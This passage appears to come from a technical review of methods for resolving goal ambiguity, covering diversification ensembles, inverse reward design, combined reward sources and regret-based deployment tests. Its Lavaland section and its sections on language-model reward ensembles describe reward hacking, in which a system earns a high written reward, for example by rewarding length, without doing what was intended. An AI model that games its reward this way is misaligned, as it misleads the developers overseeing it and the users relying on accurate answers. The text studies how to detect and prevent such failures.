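Teney and colleagues' method needs no unlabelled data during training. It uses the gradient of each model's output, which measures how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly, and penalises pairs of models whose gradients point the same way. If two models respond only to the digit, each with gradient (1, 0) for digit and photograph, the penalty is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If one responds only to the photograph instead, with gradient (0, 1), the penalty is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. Someone then chooses among the models using whatever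 extra evidence is available.

Teney and colleagues' method usually takes more models than DivDis. On the collages, Lee and colleagues found that DivDis with four heads was competitive with up to 16 models trained by that method, although the method did better with as many as 96. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, Teney and colleagues' method found only the digit.

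### Dependence on the unlabelled data and the network

DivDis favours two heads that disagree on half the unlabelled images, while D-BAT favours models that disagree on all of them. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) show how much this difference matters in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They describe unlabelled data by its spurious ratio, the share of images where the proxy gives the correct label.

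In the set of four images, the background gives the correct label for two, so the ratio is 0.5, which suits DivDis. If the set contained only a cow on sand and a camel on grass, the ratio would be 0, and the head that uses the animal would disagree with the head that uses the background on every image. D-BAT rewards this disagreement, but DivDis would penalize the two heads as if they were identical, because their predictions would share 1 bit of mutual information.

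Benoit and colleagues confirmed this pattern on the images that pair a digit with a car or truck. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other ratios. Tuning the penalty or adding hypotheses didn't make up for the loss. Both methods fell to chance as the ratio approached 1, which is unavoidable if the unlabelled photographs again show only cows on grass and camels on sand.

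A developer usually won't know the ratio, because calculating it requires knowing both the proxy and the correct labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the ratio and mixing the two penalties to match, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable ratio.

They also prove that disagreement alone can't guarantee that any hypothesis is good. For any n unlabelled images, there is a set of 2n − 1 hypotheses in which every pair disagrees on at least half the images, but no hypothesis gets more than half of them right. With four such images, that is seven hypotheses, every two of which disagree on at least two images, and each gets at most two right.

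In practice, the methods depend on networks being more likely to learn real features, such as shapes and colours, than arbitrary patterns of answers, so the choice of network matters a great deal. Benoit and colleagues tested combinations of architecture and pretraining on Waterbirds and on a set of household objects. They found that the second-best combination was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and that the best combination differed between the two datasets.

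Which network performs best also depends on the unlabelled data. In an experiment with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled images fixed and built two unlabelled sets. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% and a ResNet (a standard image network) reached 56.7%. With the other set, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

Training more hypotheses didn't help on Waterbirds with the next-best network. D-BAT scored 57.1% with any number of models from two to five, and DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%. These figures assume that someone always picks the best hypothesis, so the scores were low because none of the hypotheses was good. Lee and colleagues did benefit from using four heads on the collages, but those images were designed to contain four features.

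This weakens the case for relying on these methods to find an unknown proxy. DivDis's 82.4% on Waterbirds shows what it can do with a suitable network and data. A developer can check the result with labels from the target situations, but can't tell from a poor score whether to change the network, the penalty or the unlabelled data.

### From labels to goals

A learner can treat "rewarded" and "not rewarded" as labels and use diversification to look for several reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues did this in CoinRun with the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, or ACE:

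1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which showed it which situations brought a reward. Each situation consisted of the last two images and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action.
2. It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly by moving right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward information there.
3. ACE compared these new situations with the old ones and produced two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.
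4. A person could look at one image of a high-scoring situation for each reward function and choose the right one.
5. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin in random places, using the chosen reward function in place of a real reward.

The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two reward functions. This is the same kind of hedge that Ramachandran and Amir proposed for a learner with several candidate goals. They tested both ACE agents on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, as they had the standard agent and the fixed program:

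| Agent | Levels where it got the coin | Gain over the fixed program |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program that moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% | |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, average of both reward functions | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, reward function chosen by a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

With so many test levels, chance differences between levels would change these figures by only a few tenths of a point. The human choice added 6.28 points to the result from hedging, possibly because the prudent agent could still earn half the reward by running to the end without the coin. Armstrong and colleagues also found a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

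The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.30% of levels. The paper has no result for an agent trained with the true reward on levels like these, so it isn't clear how many of those misses were due to obstacles and how many to the wrong goal.

The ACE agents had extra training on levels with the coin in random places, and the standard agent didn't, so some of their advantage could come from familiarity with such levels. A fairer comparison would give the standard agent the same extra training, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end.

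The person could choose correctly because one of the two reward functions was the intended one. "Go to the wall" is also a candidate goal in CoinRun. If ACE had produced "go right" and "go to the wall", the person would have had to choose between two proxies. An option to reject both would at least have revealed that neither was the intended goal.

These results need independent confirmation. Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman worked at Aligned AI, a company that was testing its own algorithm. The paper describes ACE as proprietary and doesn't explain how it finds the two reward functions, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment from the paper alone.

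*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, describes a method also called ACE. It trains a system to learn concepts that fit the training data but differ on some of the unlabelled inputs. Requiring disagreement on only some inputs could avoid the problem of matching a fixed ratio. Despite the shared name, this may not be the algorithm from the CoinRun test, and publishing a related method doesn't replicate the original result.

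### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a reward model, a network that learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. To limit the harm from scoring mistakes, developers can train several reward models and use the average or lowest score.

Using the lowest score from several reward models helps with mistakes that differ between the models. Suppose one of five models overrates answers that contain a certain phrase. The other four will give those answers ordinary scores, so the phrase won't raise the lowest score.

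Combining the scores of five reward models doesn't help with a mistake that all five share. Suppose that in every pair people compared, the better answer was both more accurate and longer. All five models could learn to reward length. They might score a long, false answer between 0.85 and 0.90, and a short, correct one between 0.30 and 0.35. The false answer gets the higher score whether the developer uses the average or the lowest score. The models also agree closely, so a developer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would get no warning. Further training on these scores would push the language model towards long answers, whether or not they are true.

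Indirect evidence suggests that heads on a language model do converge in this way. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), whose experiments include text classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa, reports that heads converge to similar predictions unless something keeps them apart. Its method keeps them apart by varying their size and how much of the network each one randomly switches off during training. This increases disagreement, but the heads could disagree more and still all rely on length.

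DivDis suggests a more direct approach, in which a developer could collect pairs where one answer is longer and the other more accurate, train two heads to make independent predictions about which is better, and ask a person to judge the pairs on which the heads disagree. A language model can write such answers quickly, so unlabelled data should be easier to get than for a robot. But answers also vary in tone, confidence and flattery, so one head might learn to reward length and the other confidence, leaving neither to reward accuracy.

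### Finding data on which to disagree

Some newer methods try to avoid using a separate set of unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) modifies D-BAT so that it no longer needs one. *DIVERSE* (2026) looks for disagreement within a Rashomon set, a set of models that fit the data about equally well.

Another option is to alter the training images. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) blurs each image in a training batch with a 30% probability. The heads learn to label clean images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement can signal an unfamiliar input.

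Blurring images is unlikely to be enough to resolve ambiguity between goals. A blurred image of a cow on grass still contains both the animal and the background, so either can still be used to predict "cow". Heads that give different predictions for this image have learned different responses to blur, rather than different rules about whether the animal or the background determines the label. Pasting the cow onto sand would separate those two rules, but the developer would already need to suspect that a head might rely on the background.

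Labelled data from several places, like demonstrations in several environments, help only if the places differ in the right way. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this, using a number γ that measures how differently the environments disturb the misleading correlation. If γ is 0, it can be impossible to identify the right features even with unlimited data. If γ is above 0 and the environments vary in enough ways, the right features can be identified. In one setting, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the number needed.

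Even then, the computation may be too slow. In the paper's synthetic tests, searching every possible set of features reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with far fewer examples. But the number of sets doubles with each added feature, so 30 features give about a billion sets to check. A developer could therefore have enough data to identify the right features in principle, but no practical way to find them.

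## Treating a written reward as evidence of the intended one

Engineers often write a robot's reward function by hand. They try some numbers, watch what the robot does in a few test situations, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. The finished function assigns a reward to every situation, including ones nobody thought about while writing it.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the reward its designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants. In their example, an engineer called Alice expects her robot to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Later the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive in. But a reward with a huge lava penalty would have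 produced the same behaviour in all of Alice's tests, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

Inverse reward design (IRD) is the problem of inferring the intended reward from the written one, given the environment the designer had in mind.

### From a written reward to a posterior

The method needs a model of how designers choose what to write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

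P(written reward | R) = exp(β × R(behaviour)) / Z(R)

Here R is a candidate for the intended reward. R(behaviour) is the average total reward that R gives to the robot's behaviour in training when it follows the written reward. This is the noisily rational model again, applied to a choice between reward functions instead of paths. β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward function.

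Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior:

P(R | written reward) ∝ P(R) × exp(β × R(behaviour)) / Z(R)

The written reward affects the result of this formula only through the behaviour it produces in training. Two rewards that look nothing alike therefore give the same evidence about the intended reward if the robot behaves the same way in training under both.

The normalising constant Z(R) is the sum of exp(β × R(behaviour)) over every reward the designer could have written. The learner can't leave it out, because its value differs between candidate rewards. Suppose one candidate is a copy of another with 10 added to the reward of every path. The same behaviour is best under both, but if β is 1, leaving out Z(R) would make the copy look about 22,000 times as likely as the original.

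Z(R) is hard to compute because each term requires the learner to work out what the robot would do under a different written reward. Even ten weights with ten possible values each make 10 billion rewards, and so 10 billion planning problems. One shortcut is to use a random sample of rewards. The other replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over paths:

P(written reward | R) ≈ (exp(R(behaviour)) / sum over paths of exp(R(path)))^β

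The written reward has the same likelihood as β demonstrations would in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The learner works out how the robot behaves in training under the written reward, treats that behavior as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and runs ordinary IRL. β is larger when the designer is assumed to be better at writing rewards.

### A reward for avoiding the laptop

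Suppose the designer of the mug-carrying arm writes a penalty for being near the laptop and tests it only on the original table, where the laptop and the person are side by side. The arm follows the wall, a path worth 2 under all four candidate goals.

To keep Z small, suppose the designer could have written only six rewards. Four of them, L, P, B and N, send the arm along the wall. The fifth sends it down the middle, and the sixth sends it close past the laptop. With β = 1, Z is 4e² + e + 1 ≈ 33.3 under each of the four goals, so the reward the designer wrote, L, has a likelihood of 7.39 / 33.3 ≈ 0.22 under each. Because these likelihoods are equal, the posteriors stay at 1/4.

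The written reward counts against "keep close to the laptop", under which its likelihood is only 0.07. It cuts the odds of this goal by a factor of about 3, whereas the shortcut of treating the reward as one demonstration cuts them by 7.4. The shortcut gives a larger factor because it ignores how many of the available rewards lead to each behaviour. Four of the six lead to the wall, so a designer who chose at random would probably have picked one of those too.

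On the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends of the wall, an arm that takes L literally goes round only the laptop. Its average regret over the four goals is 10. An arm that treats all four goals as possible goes round both, with an average regret of 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues hold that rewards with similar training behaviour should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. But a designer who cared about the person would probably have mentioned the person, so equal weights for all four goals may be too sceptical. A learner can instead give the written goal a higher prior, which the likelihoods then leave unchanged. This makes little difference in this example. If the other three goals share the remaining probability equally, the arm should still go round both unless the probability of L is above 92.5%.

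Masked IRL treats omissions in the opposite way, by training the reward to ignore whatever an instruction doesn't mention. That makes sense when the speaker can see the scene, but less so when the instruction comes from a designer who never saw the lava.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a set of grid maps with a target, dirt, grass and sometimes lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. The researchers counted how many runs touched lava, comparing robots that took the written reward literally with robots that inferred a posterior over the intended reward and then planned cautiously.

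In the first two conditions, the robot could identify the terrain directly. In the side-effects condition, it had an indicator for lava, but there was no lava in training, so any weight on that indicator would have produced the same training behaviour. The posterior therefore left the weight uncertain, and the cautious robot went round the lava.

The other condition tested reward hacking, where a robot earns a high written reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. In the test, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The written reward might rely on either sensor, and the training data couldn't show which one was reliable. The cautious robot headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target. IRD reduced both kinds of failure.

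The next two conditions were more realistic, because the robot had no indicator for lava. It received 50 numbers for each square, and their typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist.

In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. Many weightings of those numbers lead to the same behaviour on known terrain but give lava very different scores. The robot was therefore uncertain about lava's reward, and the results were similar to those with direct indicators.

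In the other version, the designer trained a classifier to recognise dirt, grass and target, and defined the reward on its output. All the methods did much worse. The classifier had to give lava one of its three labels, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava square as the target. A robot that took the reward literally would then head for that square. IRD's task was also harder, because it had to use a linear reward on the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels.

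This matters for current systems because they usually perceive the world through trained networks. A classifier can discard the information that would show that the robot is somewhere new.

No human designers took part. The researchers drew the written rewards at random in the first two conditions and chose the values themselves in the others. Their model treats a designer's errors as independent, although real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly. The candidate rewards also have to include something close to the intended one. If a robot sees terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no linear reward on those amounts that expresses what the designer wants.

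### Planning for the worst case

A posterior over rewards doesn't by itself make a robot careful. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1, and the robot can reach its target in three steps across a lava square or in five steps around it. The posterior gives equal probability to three possible rewards for the lava square.

| Route | Lava is worth −10 | Lava is worth 0 | Lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
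|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Around | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

A robot that maximises the average crosses the lava, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot draw a sample of rewards from the posterior and choose the path that does best under the worst of them:

max over paths of (min over sampled rewards of the path's total reward)

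Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the worst case separately at each step. Suppose one sampled reward gives −10 to lava and another gives −10 to ice. A path across both has a worst case of −10 if the robot must use a single reward for the whole path, but −20 if it can use a different one at each step. The second approach is more cautious, and it avoided the failures much more reliably. They think this is because a small sample is unlikely to include a single reward that penalises every bad terrain.

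Worst-case planning depends on where each candidate reward puts its zero, a problem that averaging doesn't have. Suppose route A is worth 5 under one candidate and 1 under another, while route B is worth 2 and 3. The worst cases are 1 and 2, so the robot takes B. If we add 10 to every route under the second candidate, both candidates still rank the routes as before, but the worst cases become 5 and 2, so the robot takes A.

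The robot therefore needs a reference point to compare each path with under each candidate. If the reference is route B, then B scores 0 and A scores 3 or −2, so the robot takes B. The robot takes whichever route is the reference, unless the other is better under every candidate.

| Reference point | What an uncertain robot tends to do |
|---|---|
| The starting position | Stay where it is |
| Average behaviour in training | Behave as it would have in training |
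| All the paths available under the same candidate | Take a path that does fairly well under every candidate |

Comparing with average training behaviour worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which meant a familiar kind of path was usually still available. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. For example, staying put is a sensible default for a robot arm holding a mug but not for a car on a motorway. The last option, which measures a path against a smoothed version of the best total available, is close to minimising the worst-case regret.

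Caution can also make a robot miss rewards. In the table above, the robot goes round even if the unfamiliar square is really worth 10, and so misses a gain of 12. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which a worst-case planner avoids for the same reason that it avoids lava.

In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) found that cautious robots in simulated mazes stayed near the start for as long as they were unsure of the reward. He also tried an alternative to planning for the worst case, which subtracts the variance of an action's reward across the candidate reward functions from its average. A mild version did best of the four planners he compared, but penalising variance can make a robot choose an action that is worse under every candidate. Suppose one action is worth −5 under both of two equally likely candidates, and another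 is worth −3 under one and 17 under the other. The second action has an average of 7 and a variance of 100, so it scores −93. The robot chooses the first, which has no variance and scores −5.

### Writing a separate reward for each environment

A robot that knows more about the intended reward has less need for caution. One way to find out more is to have the designer write several rewards, as Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, proposed. Designers usually look for one reward that works in all their training environments. This can be frustrating, because a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Ratner and colleagues let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine them:

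P(R | all written rewards) ∝ P(R) × (product over environments of P(reward written for it | R))

The separate rewards don't have to be consistent. Suppose the arm's designer intends L and writes rewards for two new tables. On the first, the laptop is by the wall and the person is out of the way, so she penalises closeness to the laptop. On the second, the person is by the wall and the laptop is out of the way, so she rewards following the wall. Taken literally, the second reward is wrong about the laptop. But each reward only has to explain behaviour on its own table, and L is the best explanation of both. If the learner treats each reward as one demonstration, the posterior of L rises to 79%, and N has nearly all the rest. If it treats each as five demonstrations, the posterior of L is 99.9%.

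Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on grid maps and 60 people on a simulated robot arm that moved near a table, a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to set reward weights, either for one environment at a time or for all together. The researchers measured regret in environments the participants hadn't seen. Averaged over the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. People also found it much easier. On the grid maps, they gave it an average ease rating of 5.49, compared with 2.35 for writing one reward for all environments.

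Part of this improvement could have come from treating rewards as evidence rather than from writing them separately. To check, the researchers applied inverse reward design to the single reward that people had written for all the environments. This lowered regret on the grid maps, but separate rewards still did significantly better.

Follow-up studies on grid maps, with 80 people each, tested when the method helps. It worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five types of terrain. With all five, people had to set every weight in every environment, so dividing the work saved them little. With only two, both methods were easy. People saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Separate rewards still had lower regret overall.

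People wrote rewards more quickly for environments where many different rewards produce the right behaviour, but regret afterwards was higher. These environments are easy for the designer because almost any reward works, and for the same reason they tell the learner very little about which reward was intended.

These studies simplified the task by showing participants the path they were supposed to produce, so they only had to find weights that led to it. A real designer must also decide what the robot should do in each environment, and may also overlook something when making that decision.

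### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) keep a single training environment but ask more questions about it. In their example, a program books flights for Alice, who likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a penalty for price alone, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, the program picks the $7 flight she wants, and she thinks she has finished. But she has forgotten to penalize overnight flights, and the program later books one because it is cheaper.

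Ordinary inverse reward design can't fix this, because it learns from Alice's reward only that the $7 flight is the best one in training. The active version asks her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would prefer the $7 flight to either, but choosing the $8 flight over the $6 one shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

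Comparing second-best options can reveal a lot. If four written rewards lead to four different behaviours, learning which is best yields at most 2 bits, while learning the full order yields up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders. Short lists also make Z(R) quick to compute, since the sum covers only the rewards in the question.

Mindermann and colleagues chose questions by information gain and simulated the designer's answers. Their two tasks, choosing among 100 flights and moving around a grid with 20 hot or cold objects, had 20 features each. The learner asked 20 questions in each experiment, and the researchers measured its regret in 100 new environments.

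Longer lists of rewards were better for the first question, because the designer could pick out good behaviour immediately. But after as few as five questions, short lists led to lower regret than repeatedly asking the designer to choose from the full set of 10,000 rewards. By then the learner had mostly identified the best behaviour and could learn more only from comparisons between worse options. Choosing the questions carefully also helped, most of all towards the end, when a random question was unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remained.

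The researchers also tried questions that fix most of the weights and ask the designer to set only one or a few. Answers to these simple questions were enough to learn a reward in which features interact, such as one where a stop matters more on an overnight flight. But when the learner wrongly assumed that features never interact, its uncertainty fell while its regret stayed high, as happens when the intended goal isn't among the candidates.

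Asking about more rewards can't make up for a training environment that lacks the relevant situation, just as comparing routes couldn't on the original mug table. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature absent from training, and they suggest designing new environments.

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) has the robot propose environments to the designer. The designer writes a reward, and the robot updates its posterior over the intended reward. It then looks for the environment where a revised reward would tell it most about the intended one. These environments tend to be cases where the current reward fails. The paper tests the method with both simulated designers and robotics experts, on a simplified driving task in which a car has to change lanes among other vehicles and obstacles. The method found harder test cases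 and improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster. It needs a simulator that can produce the important cases, so it would find lava only if the simulator could place it on the map.

Another option is to keep asking the designer about the reward after deployment. Liampas had a simulated robot collect the environments it met into batches, then asked the designer to compare rewards in each batch. The robot identified the exact reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on batch size. With questions about a single environment, it came close after about 50 answers but never identified the reward exactly. When each new batch introduced features the robot had never seen, it needed about 40 answers. Until the designer answers, though, the robot still has to rely on caution alone in those environments.

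### When two sources disagree

A written reward may also conflict with other evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. Inferring her preference from her words gives high confidence in toast, while inferring it from her behaviour gives high confidence in cake. At least one of these inferences rests on a bad assumption about Alice, but it isn't clear which.

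When a written reward and a demonstration conflict, no candidate explains both well, and multiplying their likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires, can favour a candidate that neither supports. In the mug example, two demonstrators who wanted to protect different things made the learner almost certain of N. The same happens if a written reward sends the arm round only the laptop and a demonstration goes round only the person. A learner that instead gave L and P a probability of one half each would go round both, with a regret of 1 under either.

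Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design, or MIRD, which builds a distribution of rewards between the two:

1. Pick a random mixing share between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of paths, using that share to decide how often to follow the first reward and how often the second.
3. Run IRL on the paths as if one person with one goal had produced them all.
4. Save the resulting reward and start again.

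A robot that follows any reward from MIRD's distribution provably does at least as well by the intended reward as it would by following the worse of the two originals. This holds if the robot plans with the same level of noise that the IRL step assumes. The guarantee is limited because both originals may be bad. MIRD also keeps whatever the two originals agree on, so if both lead to the same mistake, every reward in the distribution leads to it too.

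A variant, MIRD-IF, allows for mistakes in individual weights. It mixes every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other. This covers more possibilities, but the number of combinations doubles with each weight on which the sources differ, so 20 such weights give about a million.

A small cooking simulation shows how the two methods differ. A robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast, but can't undo any of these steps. Both reward sources give 1 for pasta, but one gives 3 for cake and 0 for toast, while the other reverses those two values. The robot's planner avoids actions that would stop it from pursuing another reward in its distribution.

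| How the robot combines the sources | What it does |
|---|---|
| Adds the two rewards | Makes cake or toast |
| MIRD | Makes dough, then stops |
| MIRD-IF | Leaves the flour alone |

If one of the two sources is entirely right, Alice wants cake or toast, and making dough is useful progress. But each source may be wrong about one weight, and Alice may care about neither cake nor toast. In that case pasta is best, and the robot shouldn't use up the flour. Neither method can show which case is true, so the developer has to decide which kind of mistake is more likely.

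The researchers also varied the reward one source gave for cake, while the other gave 1 for toast. Adding the rewards always led to toast because the number for toast was larger. MIRD and MIRD-IF were less sensitive to scale, but they sometimes led the robot to do nothing. All these tests used the same toy kitchen, with five random seeds, and in none of them did the robot ask Alice what she wanted.

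### Written rewards for language models

Developers of large language models also train on a reward that stands in for what they want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this reward may come from human ratings, labels from another AI system or programs that check answers. Early in training, higher scores go with better answers. With further training, the model can start giving unfamiliar kinds of answers, for which superficial features determine the score.

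Inverse reward design addresses this problem, but few researchers seem to have applied the method to language models. Most recent work on language models and reward design instead starts with a description of a task and produces a reward. *RDA* (2026) describes an agent that searches for a reward that produces behaviour matching an instruction. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) uses language models to write rewards for tasks such as making a humanoid robot stand up. Both methods evaluate a reward by the behaviour it produces in the environment at hand, much as Alice did, so a robot could treat their rewards as evidence in the same way.

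*Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes wrongly written rewards to users' false beliefs about what an agent can do and their limited ability to predict what it will do. It uses these causes to choose questions about what the user meant. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) also considers users whose understanding of the task differs from the agent's. Inverse reward design assumes that designers can roughly predict how the robot will behave in training, so a designer with false beliefs may write a reward that misleads the learner even in training.

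The amount of computation required is probably one obstacle to using the method with language models. Calculating Z(R) exactly would require finding out how the model behaves under every reward the developer could have written, and each reward could take a separate training run. The shortcut would need only one run, in which the developer trains a model on the existing reward. The developer could then collect that model's answers to the training prompts and treat them as β demonstrations.

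If the most accurate answer to every training prompt was also the longest, the collected answers would support "be accurate" and "be long" equally. The system could then ask a person to judge prompts where a short answer is correct. But this works only if the system is considering both goals, and an ensemble of reward models that all reward length wouldn't include "be accurate".

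## Testing for leftover ambiguity before deployment

A developer can always collect another demonstration or ask another question, so they need a rule for when to stop. They can base it on how badly the system might do, judged by the goals that still fit, in the situations where people will use it. This is a better guide than the number of candidate goals left, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour.

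Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate this from the learner's posterior:

1. Draw a sample of reward functions from the posterior.
2. Under each one, calculate the regret of the planned behaviour.
3. Sort the regrets from lowest to highest.
4. Report a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of the regrets don't exceed.

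Suppose the arm is on the table, the laptop and the person are at opposite ends of the wall, and the arm plans to go round only the laptop. The learner draws ten goals from its posterior and gets L six times, N three times and B once. With the penalties from the original regret example, this plan has a regret of 0 under L, 1 under N and 19 under B.

| Plan | Ten regrets, sorted | Average | 90% quantile | 95% quantile |
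|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid only the laptop | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 19 | 2.2 | 1 | 19 |
| Avoid both | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 |

If the developer can tolerate a regret of 2, the plan that avoids only the laptop passes at the 90% level but fails at the 95% level. The plan that avoids both passes at either level. A quantile also does not depend on how large the regrets above it are. The 90% figure for the laptop-only plan would still be 1 if its regret under B were 19,000, so the level should be higher where a mistake could do more damage.

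Ten draws are too few for a reliable answer. Even if the learner's posterior is right, there is a 35% chance that all ten regrets fall below the true 90% quantile. Brown and Niekum allow for this by reporting a value further up the sorted list. For n draws, quantile q and 95% confidence, its position is

n × q + 1.645 × √(n × q × (1 − q)) − 0.5, rounded up

With 100 draws and q at 0.9, this gives the 95th value instead of the 90th. With ten draws it gives the 11th, which doesn't exist.

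Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grids where they knew the true reward. The bound on the 95% quantile was at least as high as the true regret 98% of the time, and the bound on the 99% quantile always was. The 95% bound averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An older bound by Syed and Schapire would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

In a driving simulator, one demonstration of safe driving was enough to correctly rank three policies: one that avoided other cars, one that ignored them, and one that tried to hit them. A cruder bound, which only compared how often each policy was in each lane or in a collision, ranked the safe policy last. This was because the safe policy kept to the right-hand lane more than the demonstrator did, and collisions were too rare to outweigh that difference.

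The bound is reliable only if the posterior is accurate. When the demonstrator had a 20% chance of acting at random at each step, a learner that assumed near-perfect demonstrations often computed a bound below the true regret. The true rewards in these tests also used features the learner already had, so the results don't cover cases where the intended goal is missing from the candidates.

### Stopping when the bound is low enough

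*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) turns the bound into a stopping rule. It first divides the regret by the gap between the best possible return and the return from acting at random. If the best return is 10, random behaviour earns 2 and the plan earns 8, the normalised regret is (10 − 8) / (10 − 2) = 25%. The person keeps demonstrating until the bound on normalised regret falls below a chosen percentage.

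In simulated grid and driving tasks, this rule was nearly always right about when to stop. It needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than a rule that tests the learner on held-out demonstrations. A third rule, which stops once the learned policy has stayed the same for a few demonstrations, was much less accurate. Trinh and colleagues point out that a stable policy may only mean that the latest demonstrations were all alike.

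The regret rule wrongly classified the demonstrations as sufficient in fewer than 5% of cases until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. Eleven people then taught the same two kinds of task. With the regret rule, they had to demonstrate what to do in 22% of the grid's squares, compared with 45% and 64% with the other rules. They also rated the resulting behaviour slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

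*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposed using the same bound to choose the next demonstration. When Trinh and colleagues had the learner ask about the situation with the highest bound, it needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer situations.

To detect goal misgeneralisation, a developer should calculate the bound on regret for the tables where the arm will work. On the original mug table, following the wall has a regret of 0 under L, P, B and N, so the rule would stop after one demonstration. On the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends, the same behaviour has a regret of up to 28. If the bound stays high no matter how many demonstrations the person gives on the original table, the learner needs a different kind of evidence.

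### A driving test for goals

The regret bound applies to a plan. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking a finished system with a short set of questions that works for any system, much like a driving test. A system counts as aligned to within ε if its regret, measured by the tester's reward, is at most ε from every starting situation.

The exact version, with ε at 0, assumes that the system plans perfectly for some reward function of its own, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. The system passes if its weights w′ satisfy

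w′ · (Φ of a best action − Φ of a worse action) > 0

for every situation, where the tester's reward determines which actions are best. These are the half-spaces of the feasible set, except that equality is no longer enough. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the version with ≥, but a system with that reward could do anything. A linear program then removes the redundant half-spaces to shorten the test.

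Suppose the tester's goal is L, with a penalty of 10 for passing near the laptop and 1 for each detour. On the table with the laptop and the person at opposite ends, two comparisons are enough:

| System's goal | Prefers to go round the laptop? | Prefers to go round the person? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Yes | No | Pass |
| P | No | Yes | Fail |
| B | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| N | No | No | Fail |

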